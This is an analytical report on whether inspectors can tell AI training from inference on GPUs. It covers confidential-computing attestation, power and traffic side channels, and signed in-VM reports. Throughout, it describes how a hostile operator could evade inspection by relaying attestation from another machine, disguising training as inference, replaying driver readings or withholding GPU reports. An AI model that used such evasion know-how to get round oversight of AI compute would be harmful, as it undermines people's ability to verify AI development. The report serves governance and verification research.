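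The report has no field for the time since the GPU was last reset. The nonce shows only that the GPU made the report after the inspector's request. The attestation key doesn't show when the GPU was reset either, because the GPU derives the same key from the same firmware at every boot. An inspector would have to get the time from other software.

Even then, a reset has many possible causes. According to NVIDIA's driver notes, a GPU by default needs a reset when the operator moves it between NVLink partitions (groups of linked GPUs). A recent reset may therefore mean that a new customer has taken over the GPU. Encryption can also force a restart. Each encrypted transfer between CPU and GPU uses up part of a counter, and transfers fail when it runs out. Protected PCIe cannot renew its keys while running, so the operator has to restart the confidential VM. Training and serving both move data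 between CPU and GPU, so either can reach this limit.

Combining the fields would help less than multiplying their ratios suggests, because the fields are not independent. A customer who rents a complete B200 server gets the GPU model, the number of GPUs and a recent driver in one purchase, so treating them as three separate signals would count the same fact several times. If two fields with a ratio of 1.5 each were independent, their combined ratio would be 2.25, which would raise a probability from 50% to 69%.

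### An operator who wants to mislead

An ordinary customer chooses a configuration for cost and convenience and has no reason to disguise it, so a cloud company could use the weak signals to estimate how many of its customers train models. Errors about individual customers would not matter much in that estimate. But an operator hiding a training run will choose whatever configuration makes the node look like a serving node.

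Suppose that 60% of serving nodes and 20% of training nodes use single-GPU VMs. These figures are invented. Among ordinary customers, a single-GPU report has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3, which lowers the probability of training from 50% to 25%. Now suppose that half of the companies that train want to hide it and always use single-GPU VMs, while the other half behave as before. The proportion of training nodes with single-GPU VMs becomes

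0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

If half of the companies that are training hide it, a single-GPU report is as likely to come from a training node as from a serving node. The ratio is then 1, and the report doesn't help tell them apart. If more than half hide it, the ratio rises above 1, and a single-GPU report becomes slight evidence of training. The inspector would need to know how many companies are cheating just to know whether the report is evidence for or against training, and that is close to what the inspection is supposed to find out.

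A signal remains useful against an operator who wants to hide training only if faking it is difficult or slows the work. Changing the driver takes almost no effort. Training a large model on H20s, or on GPUs in separate VMs, would make the run slower, and a company in a hurry might not accept that. The operator also cannot forge the GPU model, because the chip's signed certificates identify the hardware. But the operator could still hand over reports only from its H20s and leave out a room full of B200s, so the inspector would have to establish separately that the list of GPUs is complete.

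### What the report does establish for an inspector

The report identifies a single genuine NVIDIA GPU, unless somebody has extracted its key, so an operator cannot present one GPU as two. If the inspector also has sales or import records that list GPU identifiers, they can use the report to match a GPU in a data center to its purchase. Records showing that a company bought the chip for a training cluster would make it more likely that the GPU is used for training, but the report itself would establish only that the records concern this GPU.

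The report also establishes which approved firmware the GPU is running. This matters because altered or outdated firmware could undermine any scheme that relies on the GPU to enforce a rule or protect a measurement. A pass by itself rules out only one GPU mode, developer mode.

The view is therefore right about the GPU report alone, especially when the operator has a reason to mislead, but it does not apply to everything a confidential machine can sign. The PyTorch and vLLM servers have identical GPU firmware but run different CPU software, and a CPU quote can include measurements of that software.

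## The view that attesting the whole software stack can tell them apart

On this view, an inspector who can identify the program that sends work to a GPU may also know what job the GPU is running. A CPU quote can identify that program, along with the operating system and kernel driver underneath. The inspector would use the GPU report together with this quote.

In the documentation for its attestation service, Trust Authority, Intel (2026) states that a GPU is not a complete protected environment by itself and recommends attesting the CPU and GPU together. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, surveyed designs for protected GPUs and found that most rely on the CPU to protect the driver. A user whose modified kernel module had passed NVIDIA's checks concluded in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* that CPU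 attestation would have to cover the driver.

### How a quote identifies the software

A confidential VM begins as empty memory. The hypervisor copies in the VM's firmware, which will find and start the operating system. Since the machine's owner controls the hypervisor, a component separate from the hypervisor keeps a running hash of everything copied in. In Intel's TDX, this component is a small program that Intel signs and the CPU isolates, and in AMD's SEV-SNP, it is a security processor inside the chip. The hash becomes final when the VM starts and is called the launch measurement.

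The operating system usually comes from a disk after launch, so the launch measurement doesn't cover it. TDX has four registers for whatever the VM loads later. Each program hashes the next one before starting it, then extends a register in the same way as the GPU's firmware does:

*new* = hash(*old*, *digest*)

Here *old* is the register's current value and *digest* is the hash of the component about to run. Suppose a register starts at 0000 and the kernel, the core of the operating system, has the digest a31f. The register becomes hash(0000, a31f), say 5e20. The kernel's start-up files have the digest 77b2, so the register next becomes hash(5e20, 77b2), say c418. If somebody alters the kernel, its digest changes and the register might become 91d7 instead of 5e20. The altered kernel can extend the register further, but it can't practically find a digest that leads from 91d7 to c418.

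The VM also keeps a log of each digest and the component it belongs to. The log is unsigned, but a verifier can use it to recompute the register's value and compare the result with the signed one. When a value doesn't match, the log helps the verifier find the component that changed.

AMD's report has a launch measurement but no extendable registers. A common solution places hashes of the kernel, its start-up files and its settings in the VM's initial memory, so that the launch measurement covers them. The firmware then starts only what matches the hashes. Another solution is a virtual TPM, a small isolated program inside the VM that provides extendable registers.

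The driver, the CUDA libraries and the serving program are still on the disk, which Linux can check with a feature called dm-verity. The person who builds the disk image divides it into four-kilobyte blocks and hashes each one, then hashes the hashes in groups until a single root hash remains. A 100-gigabyte image has about 24 million blocks and needs four levels of hashes. The root hash goes into the kernel's settings, which the boot measurements cover. The kernel checks each block against the hashes when reading it and reports an error if the block has been altered.

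A quote that matches such an image therefore covers the kernel driver, which the GPU report leaves out. It covers the application only if the application is on the measured disk or something in the VM measures the application before starting it. In Intel's published sample result, the first three registers contain hashes and the fourth, which is left for applications by convention, contains zeros because no application had been recorded there. If that VM downloaded its containers after start-up, its quote would identify the operating system but not the job.

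The quote also has a free 64-byte field, which software in the VM fills before the CPU signs. This field usually holds a hash of a public key and the verifier's nonce. Because the matching private key never leaves the VM, the verifier can use the public key to set up an encrypted connection and know that the measured software is at the other end.

### Binding the quote to the GPU report

Suppose an operator has two machines. Machine A runs a published serving image in a confidential VM, and its GPU is idle. Machine B trains a model. When an inspector sends a nonce, the operator gets a CPU quote from A and a GPU report from B, then presents them as evidence about one machine. Both are new and validly signed, so the inspector would wrongly conclude that B's GPU is serving.

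Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, raised this problem in the abstract of a June conference talk. They list several challenges that NVIDIA has met, including binding separate components into trusted subsystems to prevent relay and substitution attacks. They also describe the task for the Vera Rubin rack, where dozens of GPUs, CPUs and NVSwitches have to be attested as one system.

Intel's combined check doesn't fully solve the problem. Its client software collects separate evidence from the confidential VM and the GPU driver. Trust Authority verifies the CPU quote, sends the GPU report to NVIDIA's service, and puts both results into one signed token. The token shows that both checks passed, but Intel notes that the GPU may be in the same server or a remote one, so the token doesn't by itself show that this VM controls this GPU.

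The hardware would solve more of the problem if it worked as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes, with the GPU releasing its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. But Gu and colleagues observed the driver and GPU agreeing on keys during start-up, before any verifier had seen a report, and a user can mark the GPU as ready by hand. The binding therefore has to come from software that the quote covers:

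1. The inspector sends a nonce to a program in the confidential VM.
2. The program uses the VM's own driver to request a report from each GPU with that nonce. It checks that each report comes from a GPU with which the driver has an encrypted session.
3. The program hashes the GPU reports and the nonce together, puts the result in the free field, and requests a CPU quote.
4. The inspector checks the quote, hashes the GPU reports again, and compares the result with the free field.

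Step 2 matters most because any program can put a hash of somebody else's GPU report in the free field. The inspector must therefore know from the measurements that this program accepts reports only from its own GPUs. If it does, the trick with machines A and B fails, because the program on A has no session with B's GPU.

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that in these modes, VMs do not share GPUs and only the driver in the assigned VM can access a GPU. A second VM therefore can't train on a GPU while the first one answers the inspector.

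Some cluster software already combines CPU and GPU evidence. *C8s* (2026) describes a confidential version of Kubernetes, the standard system for running containers on many machines. Each node with GPUs includes the GPU evidence in its attestation report, and a verification service checks that evidence alongside the CPU measurement. The design treats the CPU as the anchor of trust for the whole node.

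### A published serving image

Suppose an AI company agrees to run its serving nodes on an image whose source code an inspector can read. The image contains Linux, NVIDIA's driver, a serving program such as vLLM, and the program that binds the evidence. It contains no code for updating weights. vLLM runs on PyTorch, which includes functions for training, so the builder has to remove these functions or make sure that only the serving program can call PyTorch. The builder also disables remote login and prevents the VM from running any program that is not on the read-only disk.

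The inspector builds the image from its source code and calculates the expected values. Before loading a model, the image extends register 3 with a hash of the weights, which the company has declared. The node has eight GPUs. The short hashes below are invented.

| Evidence | Expected value | What a match establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | 4f0a | The VM started with the published firmware |
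| Registers 0 to 2 | 8b13, c418, 2de6 | The VM loaded the published kernel and settings, including the disk's root hash |
| Register 3 | e5c9 | The image measured the declared weights before loading them |
| Debug setting | Off | The owner cannot use the CPU's debug functions to read or change the VM's memory |
| Free field | Hash of the nonce and the eight GPU reports | The measured program collected these reports for this check |
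| GPU reports | Eight passes with eight different identifiers | The GPUs are genuine, distinct and running approved firmware |

If every value matches, the inspector may conclude that a VM running this image controlled these eight GPUs at the time of the check. Since the image cannot change weights, the GPUs were either generating output from the declared model or idle.

The inspector cannot conclude that the output went to users, because a reinforcement learning program on another machine could send requests to this node and train on the answers. If the image can both train and serve, the inspector can conclude even less. The result also applies only to these GPUs.

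The attestation also applies only to the time it was made. The company could shut down the VM a minute later, reset the GPUs and start training. The inspector can make this harder by requesting evidence at random times and requiring a quick answer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, suggests this for checking that required firmware stays in place. Its other options include a hardware counter that records any time the chip spends without the firmware, and electricity meters that show whether the machine has run continuously.

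The verifier also has to check more than whether the values match. In Intel's sample result, the signatures are valid and debugging is off, but the CPU's security firmware is marked "OutOfDate", with six security advisories listed. The verifier has to decide whether to accept a quote from a CPU with known flaws.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an honest serving node returns a complete match in 98% of checks, and a node that is secretly training does so in 0.1% of checks by exploiting a flaw in the image or the hardware. The likelihood ratio is then 0.001 / 0.98, or about 1/1,000, so a match lowers the probability of training from 50% to about 0.1%. The GPU report alone has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the probability at 50%.

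A mismatch is much weaker evidence for the opposite conclusion, because the company may have updated its kernel or deployed a new model without telling the inspector.

### Companies that publish their serving software

Several companies already run something like the published image to protect their users' privacy. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the software images for its servers and records their measurements in a public, append-only log. The phone sends a request only to servers whose attested measurements are in the log. These servers use Apple's own chips, so the system shows that the method works at scale but does not test NVIDIA's part of it.

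Meta's Private Processing, announced in 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp, is closer to the worked example because it uses confidential VMs with GPUs in confidential mode. Meta has an outside party keep a log of the software images its servers may run. Tinfoil, a start-up, serves openly available models on confidential NVIDIA GPUs. It publishes its source code, and the customer's software compares the attested measurements with a public record of the build.

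In all three systems, the user's device or software checks the evidence before it sends private data. An inspector could use the same evidence to confirm that a node runs published serving software. But the companies produce this evidence only for the nodes that answer users' requests, and a company can train models on other machines without breaking its privacy promise.

Most large providers offer nothing comparable for their main models. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate models in use, finds that Google's Vertex AI does not offer attested inference for Gemini through its interface, although Google's notebook product supports confidential VMs. Amazon has protected CPU environments, but its model service, Bedrock, does not offer inference inside them. Anthropic and OpenAI do not document confidential inference. The survey still rates the technique as near-term because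 the hardware is in production, and estimates that providers could comply with a mandate if given two or three years.

### Attesting training itself

A company can also use attestation to prove that a job is training, and which data and settings it used. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this with Intel's SGX, an older technology that protects a single program, called an enclave, instead of a whole VM.

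Laminator has separate enclaves for examining a dataset, training a model, testing it and running it. Each enclave's measurement covers its Python code and the libraries it uses, including PyTorch. The training enclave hashes the dataset as it reads it, trains the model, and hashes the finished weights. It then puts a hash of the result in the free field of the SGX quote. The quote links the model, its architecture, the training data and the training program. The inference enclave does the same for a model, an input and an output.

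A verifier can tell training from inference by looking up the enclave's measurement in a list of approved enclaves. Duddu and colleagues assume that the company under examination may lie and that it controls the operating system and hypervisor, which is close to an inspector's situation.

They measured the cost on six small models, each averaged over five runs. These are three of the results for training:

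| Model | Weights | Time for the whole job inside SGX | Time added by attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income prediction, small | 12,290 | 11 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| Age group from a photograph, large | 14.7 million | 10.7 hours | 1.4 seconds |
| Opinion of a film review, large | 2.0 million | 59 hours | 0.12 seconds |

The largest overhead across all six was 0.32%, for the smallest model. These figures compare attested training inside SGX with unattested training inside SGX, so they exclude the overhead of SGX itself. The models are also thousands of times smaller than today's language models, and they ran on a CPU.

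Laminator's overhead grows with the size of the files and hardly at all with the amount of training. Hashing 100 megabytes took about 1.1 seconds. At that speed, one machine would need about 31 hours to hash ten terabytes of training data, but several machines could share the work, and a large training run lasts weeks or months.

Attesting a single answer took about 30 to 130 milliseconds, which added between 40% and 3,955% to the time for one inference on these small models. The alternative is to attest a signing key once, when the enclave starts, and sign each answer with it in software. This reduces the overhead to between 17% and 117%, based on the paper's timings. (The paper prints these figures as ratios under a percentage heading, which makes them look a hundred times smaller.) A large language model takes seconds to write a long answer, so the same fixed delay would matter much less.

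Duddu and colleagues planned to extend the system to H100s. PAL\*M, a later system cited in *Beyond Training*, uses Intel TDX and an H100 to apply the approach to large language models.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) takes a different route that works with GPUs that have no confidential mode. Its purpose is to certify differentially private training, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its data. A protected environment on the CPU holds the weights, updates them, and adds the random noise that privacy requires. An ordinary GPU does the heavy calculation of the adjustments, and the CPU recalculates a random sample to check it. If the CPU checks 1% of the steps and the GPU returns false results in 100 of them, the chance of catching at least one is

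1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

In this design, the program that changes the weights has to run inside the attested environment, so the CPU's evidence directly identifies the job as training. But all the methods in this research work only if the company chooses to attest the job. Attestation can prove to an inspector that a company did the training it declared, but it can't reveal a training run that the company hides by not attesting it.

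### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

Researchers who work on AI treaties want to use attestation for both purposes, to confirm declared jobs and to show that nothing else ran.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that a protected environment hash a model's weights and inference code when inspectors evaluate the model, and again when the company deploys it. Matching hashes show that the company serves the model the inspectors tested. To connect the model with its training, inspectors would repeat parts of the training run and compare the resulting weights. The paper estimates that this could be ready in one to four years, but says it is uncertain whether existing AI chips can be made secure enough.

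*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other facts that attestation might prove, such as that a company ran a certain safety test, did not train on a prohibited dataset, or kept its total training below a limit. It calls scale the main obstacle, saying that confidential GPUs do not support multi-GPU work. That is out of date for a single machine, since Hopper and Blackwell both have modes that cover eight GPUs, but the largest training runs use many thousands.

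Showing that nothing else ran requires accounting for all of the available computing time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a secure processor to AI hardware that would issue a receipt for each job and could confirm that a chip was idle. A company would show that none of its jobs contributed to a training run above the limit, and that the receipts add up to the full capacity of its data centers. Suppose a data center has 1,000 GPUs available for 720 hours in a month, or 720,000 GPU-hours. If receipts cover 690,000 GPU-hours of serving and 25,000 of idle time, then 5,000 are missing, so a hidden training run could have used at most 0.7% of the total. A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), adds that inspectors could check whether every publicly available model corresponds to a reported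 training run.

Baker and colleagues give the most detailed proposal for distinguishing training from inference. An operator loading a job would declare which of the two it is and where in memory the weights and data will be. Approved system software would then check the declaration against the code and data in use. In training, for example, the GPUs repeatedly combine their adjustments to the weights, and the main output is a set of weights. The chip would sign a certificate containing either the result of the check or a log for later analysis.

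This scheme doesn't need a fixed, published image, so a company could keep its code secret and change it every day. But it poses a much harder technical problem, because an operator could disguise a trained model as harmless output, or generate training data inside the cluster so that none appears to come in. Baker and colleagues list reliable checks against such disguises among the problems researchers still have to solve.

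They also plan for an operator who deletes a certificate. The chip could count the certificates it issues, or slow down unless the inspector confirms receiving them. An operator might also connect unapproved chips to an approved cluster, so the approved chips would have to check each other's software.

Some parts of a system for attesting the whole software stack exist. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing for private safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. None of these papers demonstrates a complete system that reports whether the GPUs in a working data center are training or serving.

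### When the inspector distrusts the owner

Confidential computing is designed to protect a tenant from the owner of the machine. The objection is that it may not be safe for an inspector to rely on when they suspect the owner of hiding a training run.

Confidential computing is already designed to protect against a dishonest hardware owner. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes networks in which customers rent computers from strangers and use attestation to check the VM before they send it any work. This protection is as useful to an inspector as it is to a customer.

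However, the tenant is no longer on the verifier's side. An AI company with its own data center is both tenant and owner, so it chooses the software and controls the building. To deal with this, the inspector can approve the software image in advance and make sure it doesn't let the company run other code.

A company or government hiding a training run also has a stronger motive than a cloud provider, and it can spend months practicing on spare machines. NVIDIA puts sophisticated physical attacks outside the scope of its design. If the owner extracted the key that signs a CPU's quotes, it could sign a quote for the published image while running any software. Intel's results include a platform identifier, so an inspector might notice if the same CPU appeared in several machines, but not if the owner used each extracted key for only one machine.

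Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips would withstand such an opponent. They cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. They also note that NVIDIA's GPUs handle security on a processor that also performs many other functions, while the experts they interviewed preferred a separate part of the chip dedicated to security. Hardware flaws usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. However, they acknowledge that the existing features may turn out to be secure enough.

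Attestation between rival states also requires trust in the manufacturers, and China might not trust measurements that depend on keys and firmware from Intel and NVIDIA, both American companies. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides produce the expected values together, and that they take apart randomly chosen chips and compare them with the published design. These steps would require the manufacturers to reveal far more than they do now.

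The worked example assumed that a node secretly training could produce a match once in a thousand checks. That may be reasonable for a company that risks fines and whistleblowers and has no laboratory for attacking chips. If a government could do it one time in five, the ratio would be 0.2 / 0.98, and a match would lower the probability of training from 50% to only about 17%.

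## The view that confidential mode removes better evidence

A list of software is indirect evidence about a job. The GPU's activity is more direct evidence, because training includes a backward pass and an optimizer update (the step that changes the weights), and serving includes neither. An observer who could watch the GPU closely enough would recognize these steps even if the company kept its code secret and changed it daily. On this view, confidential mode makes an inspector's work harder, because NVIDIA built it to hide a tenant's activity from the machine's owner.

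The argument is most persuasive for rented GPUs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites proposals for cloud companies to keep records of their customers' computing and help verify it for regulators. A cloud company that can watch its own machines could do this without the customer's help, but if the customer uses confidential mode, the company has to ask the customer for evidence.

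### What the owner can no longer see

Confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters, which record activity such as how often the arithmetic units are busy. A profiler can otherwise read them separately for each GPU kernel, a small program that does one step of a calculation. Rahman and Tajdari describe WAVE, a system by Xu and colleagues (2026) that used 24 of these counters to identify types of inference work with 87% to 93% accuracy. WAVE did not try to separate training from inference. Its profiler also made jobs take 13 to 54 times as long, so an inspector could use it only for short samples.

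Gu and colleagues measured how much the GPU's firewall hides by reading an H100's entire 16-megabyte space of control registers from the host, once with confidential mode off and once with it on. With it off, 7.94% of the fields returned a value other than zero or an error. With it on, 1,042 fields, or 0.02%, did. NVIDIA has not published what most of these registers do, so nobody outside the company can say how much the hidden ones would have revealed about a job.

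Profiling would have been the most useful signal, because a profiler can record the name, start and duration of every GPU kernel, including those that run the backward pass and update the model's weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that NVIDIA's Nsight Systems profiler still starts on a B200 in confidential mode but automatically disables its tracing of GPU work. The GPU's ordinary event timers also become unreliable and can return negative durations. The tenant loses these tools too, which limits what a program inside the confidential VM can report.

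Most servers have a small management computer on the motherboard with its own network connection. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, this computer can normally read a GPU's temperature and performance counters. Over a day, such readings could distinguish a steady training load from a changing serving load. Confidential mode limits this access to anonymous information about the card's health and disables JTAG, a hardware debugging port. The white paper does not list the health readings, so they may still include temperature.

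Encrypting the traffic between CPU and GPU hides the programs, prompts and training examples it contains. Gu and colleagues cite two earlier studies that reconstructed neural networks by monitoring memory and PCIe traffic, an attack that encryption now makes much harder. NVLink traffic, which Blackwell encrypts, could also have helped to identify the job, because GPUs serving a large model exchange only intermediate results, not adjustments to the weights. Hopper leaves these links unencrypted, but reading them would require tapping very fast connections inside the machine.

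### What remains visible

Encryption hides the content of network and storage traffic but not its size or timing, and the host still operates the network cards and disks. Take a model with 70 billion weights. If several nodes train copies of it together, they must combine an adjustment for every weight at each step. At two bytes each, that is

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes

per copy per step, unless the company compresses the adjustments or combines them less often. A serving node sends mostly text. In one of the Blackwell benchmark's tests, eight B200s in confidential mode generated about 5,700 tokens per second, which at four bytes of text per token is only 23 kilobytes per second.

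The amount of traffic between machines is not conclusive evidence of whether a workload is training, though. Some serving systems read prompts on one machine and write answers on another, sending large amounts of intermediate data between the two, while a training job that fits on one node needs no other machines.

Storage traffic differs as well. A training program regularly saves its progress in case a machine fails. Each save takes 840 gigabytes for this model, at 12 bytes per weight for the precise copy and the running averages. A serving node reads 140 gigabytes of weights when it starts and then reads little from disk.

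Network traffic could even help identify reinforcement learning, where a node that only generates answers looks much like a serving node. The training program has to send that node new weights periodically, while a serving node can keep the same weights for weeks. Repeated deliveries of 140 gigabytes would be suspicious, although a company could send smaller updates containing only the changes. All of these differences follow from how the jobs work, but an inspector would need measurements from real clusters to know how reliable they are.

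Gu and colleagues found further signals in the shared memory that the driver and GPU use to communicate. On the H100, the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GSP, the processor that manages the GPU, but leaves the headers readable. The host can read each command's sequence number, how many blocks it takes up, and how far each side has read through the queue. How long a transfer through the GSP takes also depends on its size. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, and transfers of 4,096 bytes took much longer. The host can also read the commands that erase freed GPU memory, which reveal when a program has released memory.

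Gu and colleagues point out that these leaks could help an observer infer what the GPU is doing, but their experiments do not test whether the leaks distinguish training from serving. If kernel submissions pass through the readable queue, the host could count them and look for the regular pattern of training steps. The Blackwell benchmark reports that every kernel the CPU submits goes through the GSP, which would make this possible, but Gu and colleagues describe separate channels for CUDA programs, which they could not examine fully. They have reported the leaks to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the headers, so an inspection method that relied on the leaks might stop working after an update.

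### Identifying training from power use

Power draw is the best-studied signal that remains. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles (2026)* cites earlier measurements from cloud data centers of how many extra servers an operator could safely connect to the same power supply. Serving left room for about 21% more servers, but training left room for only about 3% because the servers reached their peaks together. *From Servers to Sites (2026)* explains that serving is less regular because the GPUs switch rapidly between reading prompts, writing answers at lower power, and waiting for requests.

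Rahman and Tajdari tested whether software could use nine readings from NVIDIA's driver, including power, temperature, memory use and traffic to the CPU, to recognize training. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from laptop chips to the B200. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at separating training from everything else and wrongly flagged about 3% of other workloads as training.

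They then ran five rounds in which they disguised training and retrained the classifier. The hardest disguises mixed short periods of training with inference and were designed with full knowledge of the previous classifier. The new classifier caught 43% to 87% of these when it had not seen the method before. These results assume that nobody tampers with the readings. A company that controls the driver could replay old readings from a serving job while it trains a model.

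Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current sensor around an H200's power cables. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen. The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training, because it mostly moves data in memory and draws less power than the steps around it.

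They assumed a hostile operator, so they also recorded four ways of disguising training as inference. They tested the classifier on each method after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three methods, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth, which mixed inference with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. A rule based on the dip in power during the optimizer update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. However, the experiment used only one GPU, and an inspector would need a sensor inside every server.

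A meter on a whole building would be easier to install and protect. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* and looked for the cycle in which GPUs calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. This cycle repeats about once a second, but its frequency drifts when, for example, one GPU overheats and the others have to wait for it. Their detector therefore looks for the most likely path of the frequency over time. With five minutes of data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and raised false alarms in 1% of serving cases.

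An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.96 / 0.01 = 96, which would raise the probability of training from 50% to 99%. But at a 1% false-alarm rate per five minutes, an honest site would produce about three false alarms a day, so an inspector would have to combine results over a longer period.

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight disguises, and only extreme changes in the amount of work per step defeated the detector. The best version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a day, the detector caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. If every hidden run used this disguise, a day without an alarm would lower the probability of training from 50% to about 12%. In small-scale training, the disguise required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

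These figures come from simulated power data, including the researchers' own model of serving, and power data from real data centers may be messier. The detector also responds to any job with a similar cycle. It would work less well on training without a regular cycle, and nodes that generate answers for reinforcement learning may not have one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns more generally that training and inference may become harder to distinguish as they converge.

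### How much confidential mode changes

Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp describe a test in confidential mode. The power signature should remain mostly intact, because the mode added almost no overhead to the GPU's calculations in the Blackwell benchmark. In training, encryption lengthens the phase in which GPUs exchange results, so the cycle in power draw should slow slightly but not disappear.

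Confidential mode can affect serving more. When an unmodified serving program waited for encrypted transfers on a B200, the GPU's average power fell from 687 to 543 watts. A classifier trained on data from GPUs in ordinary mode might therefore need new examples from GPUs in confidential mode.

The loss of counters and profiling matters most to a cloud company watching a tenant, because the company, not the tenant, controls the machine. But part of that loss comes from how the company rents out the GPU. When a VM has a whole GPU to itself, the NVIDIA driver runs inside that VM, with or without confidential mode, so the tenant already has the nine readings used by Rahman and Tajdari. Even without confidential mode, the company would have had to get its readings through the management computer or directly from the registers.

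An inspector visiting an AI company's own data center loses less useful evidence to confidential mode. Even with the mode off, the company's staff would control the software that reads the GPU's counters and could forge its output. Separate sensors would give the inspector more trustworthy evidence, and confidential mode does not disable them.

Those sensors can reveal more than the inspector needs to know. *Energon (2025)* found that different language models had distinct power patterns on data center GPUs, which could help someone identify the model. A company that uses confidential mode to protect its models may therefore object to a fast sensor on every GPU, though a slow meter for the whole building would reveal less.

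### A signed report from inside the VM

Supporters of attestation have a reply: a program inside the confidential VM can record the job's activity and sign a summary for the inspector. The CPU quote would cover this program, which could work as follows:

1. The program creates a signing key and links it to the CPU quote through the free field.
2. While the job runs, the program records the GPUs' power and utilization, the work that the VM submits to them, and any changes to the model's weights.
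3. Every hour, it signs a summary that includes a sequence number and the inspector's latest nonce.

A summary might show that in one hour, eight GPUs used 5.1 kilowatt-hours and generated 18 million tokens, and that the hash of the weights was e5c9 at both the start and the end. This would be more specific than a power recording, because it would directly show that the declared weights had not changed. The program would also have to check that no other process was training a second copy of the model in the same GPU memory.

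The reporting program can still work without the GPU profiler, but it is less precise. The Blackwell benchmark lists methods that remain available, such as profiling the CPU code, marking sections of a program, and measuring its overall speed. It also reports power and utilization figures for GPUs in confidential mode, but not where they were read. If all nine driver readings are available inside the VM, the program could run Rahman and Tajdari's classifier there and send the inspector only the result.

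Rahman and Tajdari set three requirements for trusting such a system. The program must get its readings from a source the company cannot alter, it must sign them with a key rooted in hardware and prevent replays, and the inspector must be able to verify the monitoring software. A confidential VM can meet the last two if the CPU's protections hold. The first is harder because the GPU signs its firmware measurements but not its power readings. The inspector has to trust the driver that passes those readings on, so the driver must be part of the approved image and nobody at the company must have administrator rights inside the VM.

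Sequence numbers would expose a missing summary, but the inspector would still need a complete list of the GPUs.

| | Observation from outside | Signed report from inside the VM |
|---|---|---|
| What it uses | Power, network traffic and storage traffic | Driver readings, submitted work and hashes of the weights |
| What the company must do | Allow sensors on its site | Run approved software and hand over every report |
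| What the inspector must trust | The sensors and their installation | The CPU, the GPU and all software that could alter the report |
| Test results | 97% accuracy on one GPU (Gargiulo and Kulp); at least 96% of undisguised runs in simulation (Kimpson and colleagues) | 98.2% accuracy from driver readings, if nobody alters them (Rahman and Tajdari) |
| How a company could cheat | Disguise the training, usually at a cost in speed or computing | Forge a CPU quote, or train on GPUs that do not report |
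| Role of confidential mode | Not needed; probably a small effect on power | Protects the program and its readings from the host |

An inspector could check the power use that GPUs report against an external meter. Rahman and Tajdari did this on a small scale, comparing a GPU's power readings with those from a smart plug during 49 workloads. Suppose the signed reports from a data center server show that its eight GPUs together use an average of 5.1 kilowatts, and its processors, fans and other parts normally use another 2. If a meter on the server's power supply shows 9 kilowatts, 1.9 kilowatts are unexplained, enough to run at least one more B200. A company that could forge the reports would also have to make them agree with the meter.

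## Does known software settle what the job is

Knowing a node's program is enough to know its job only if the image allows just one kind of job, and many images allow several. With those images, an inspector knows what the node can do but not which job it is running, even if every measurement in the CPU quote is correct, the quote covers the VM controlling the node's GPUs, and the inspector has read the source code of the whole image. The view that attestation can tell training from serving assumes that an inspector who knows the program also knows the job.

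### A general image with PyTorch and a shell

A research machine often has Linux, PyTorch and a shell for typing commands. A user can start either a training script or a server from the shell, and the quote can be the same for both. Hashing each program file before it starts would help little, because Python reads scripts as ordinary data and PyTorch can compile new GPU code while a job runs.

The inspector may conclude only that the node can do either job. An honest company has good reasons to use such an image because its researchers change their code every day, so finding one is not a sign of cheating.

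### A serving image that accepts new weights

Unlike the published serving image in the earlier example, ordinary vLLM has code for changing weights. *Native RL APIs in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard interface that lets a training program replace the weights of a running server. The training program opens a connection, tells the server to prepare, sends the weights in one or more pieces, and tells the server to finish. The server can pause half-written answers during the update and continue them with the new weights.

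According to vLLM's *Weight Transfer* documentation, the web addresses that control these updates work only if the operator turns on a development setting. Another setting lets users add LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights, to a running server. vLLM warns against using this setting in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. Because these settings determine whether the same program accepts new weights, the inspector has to check that the measurements cover both.

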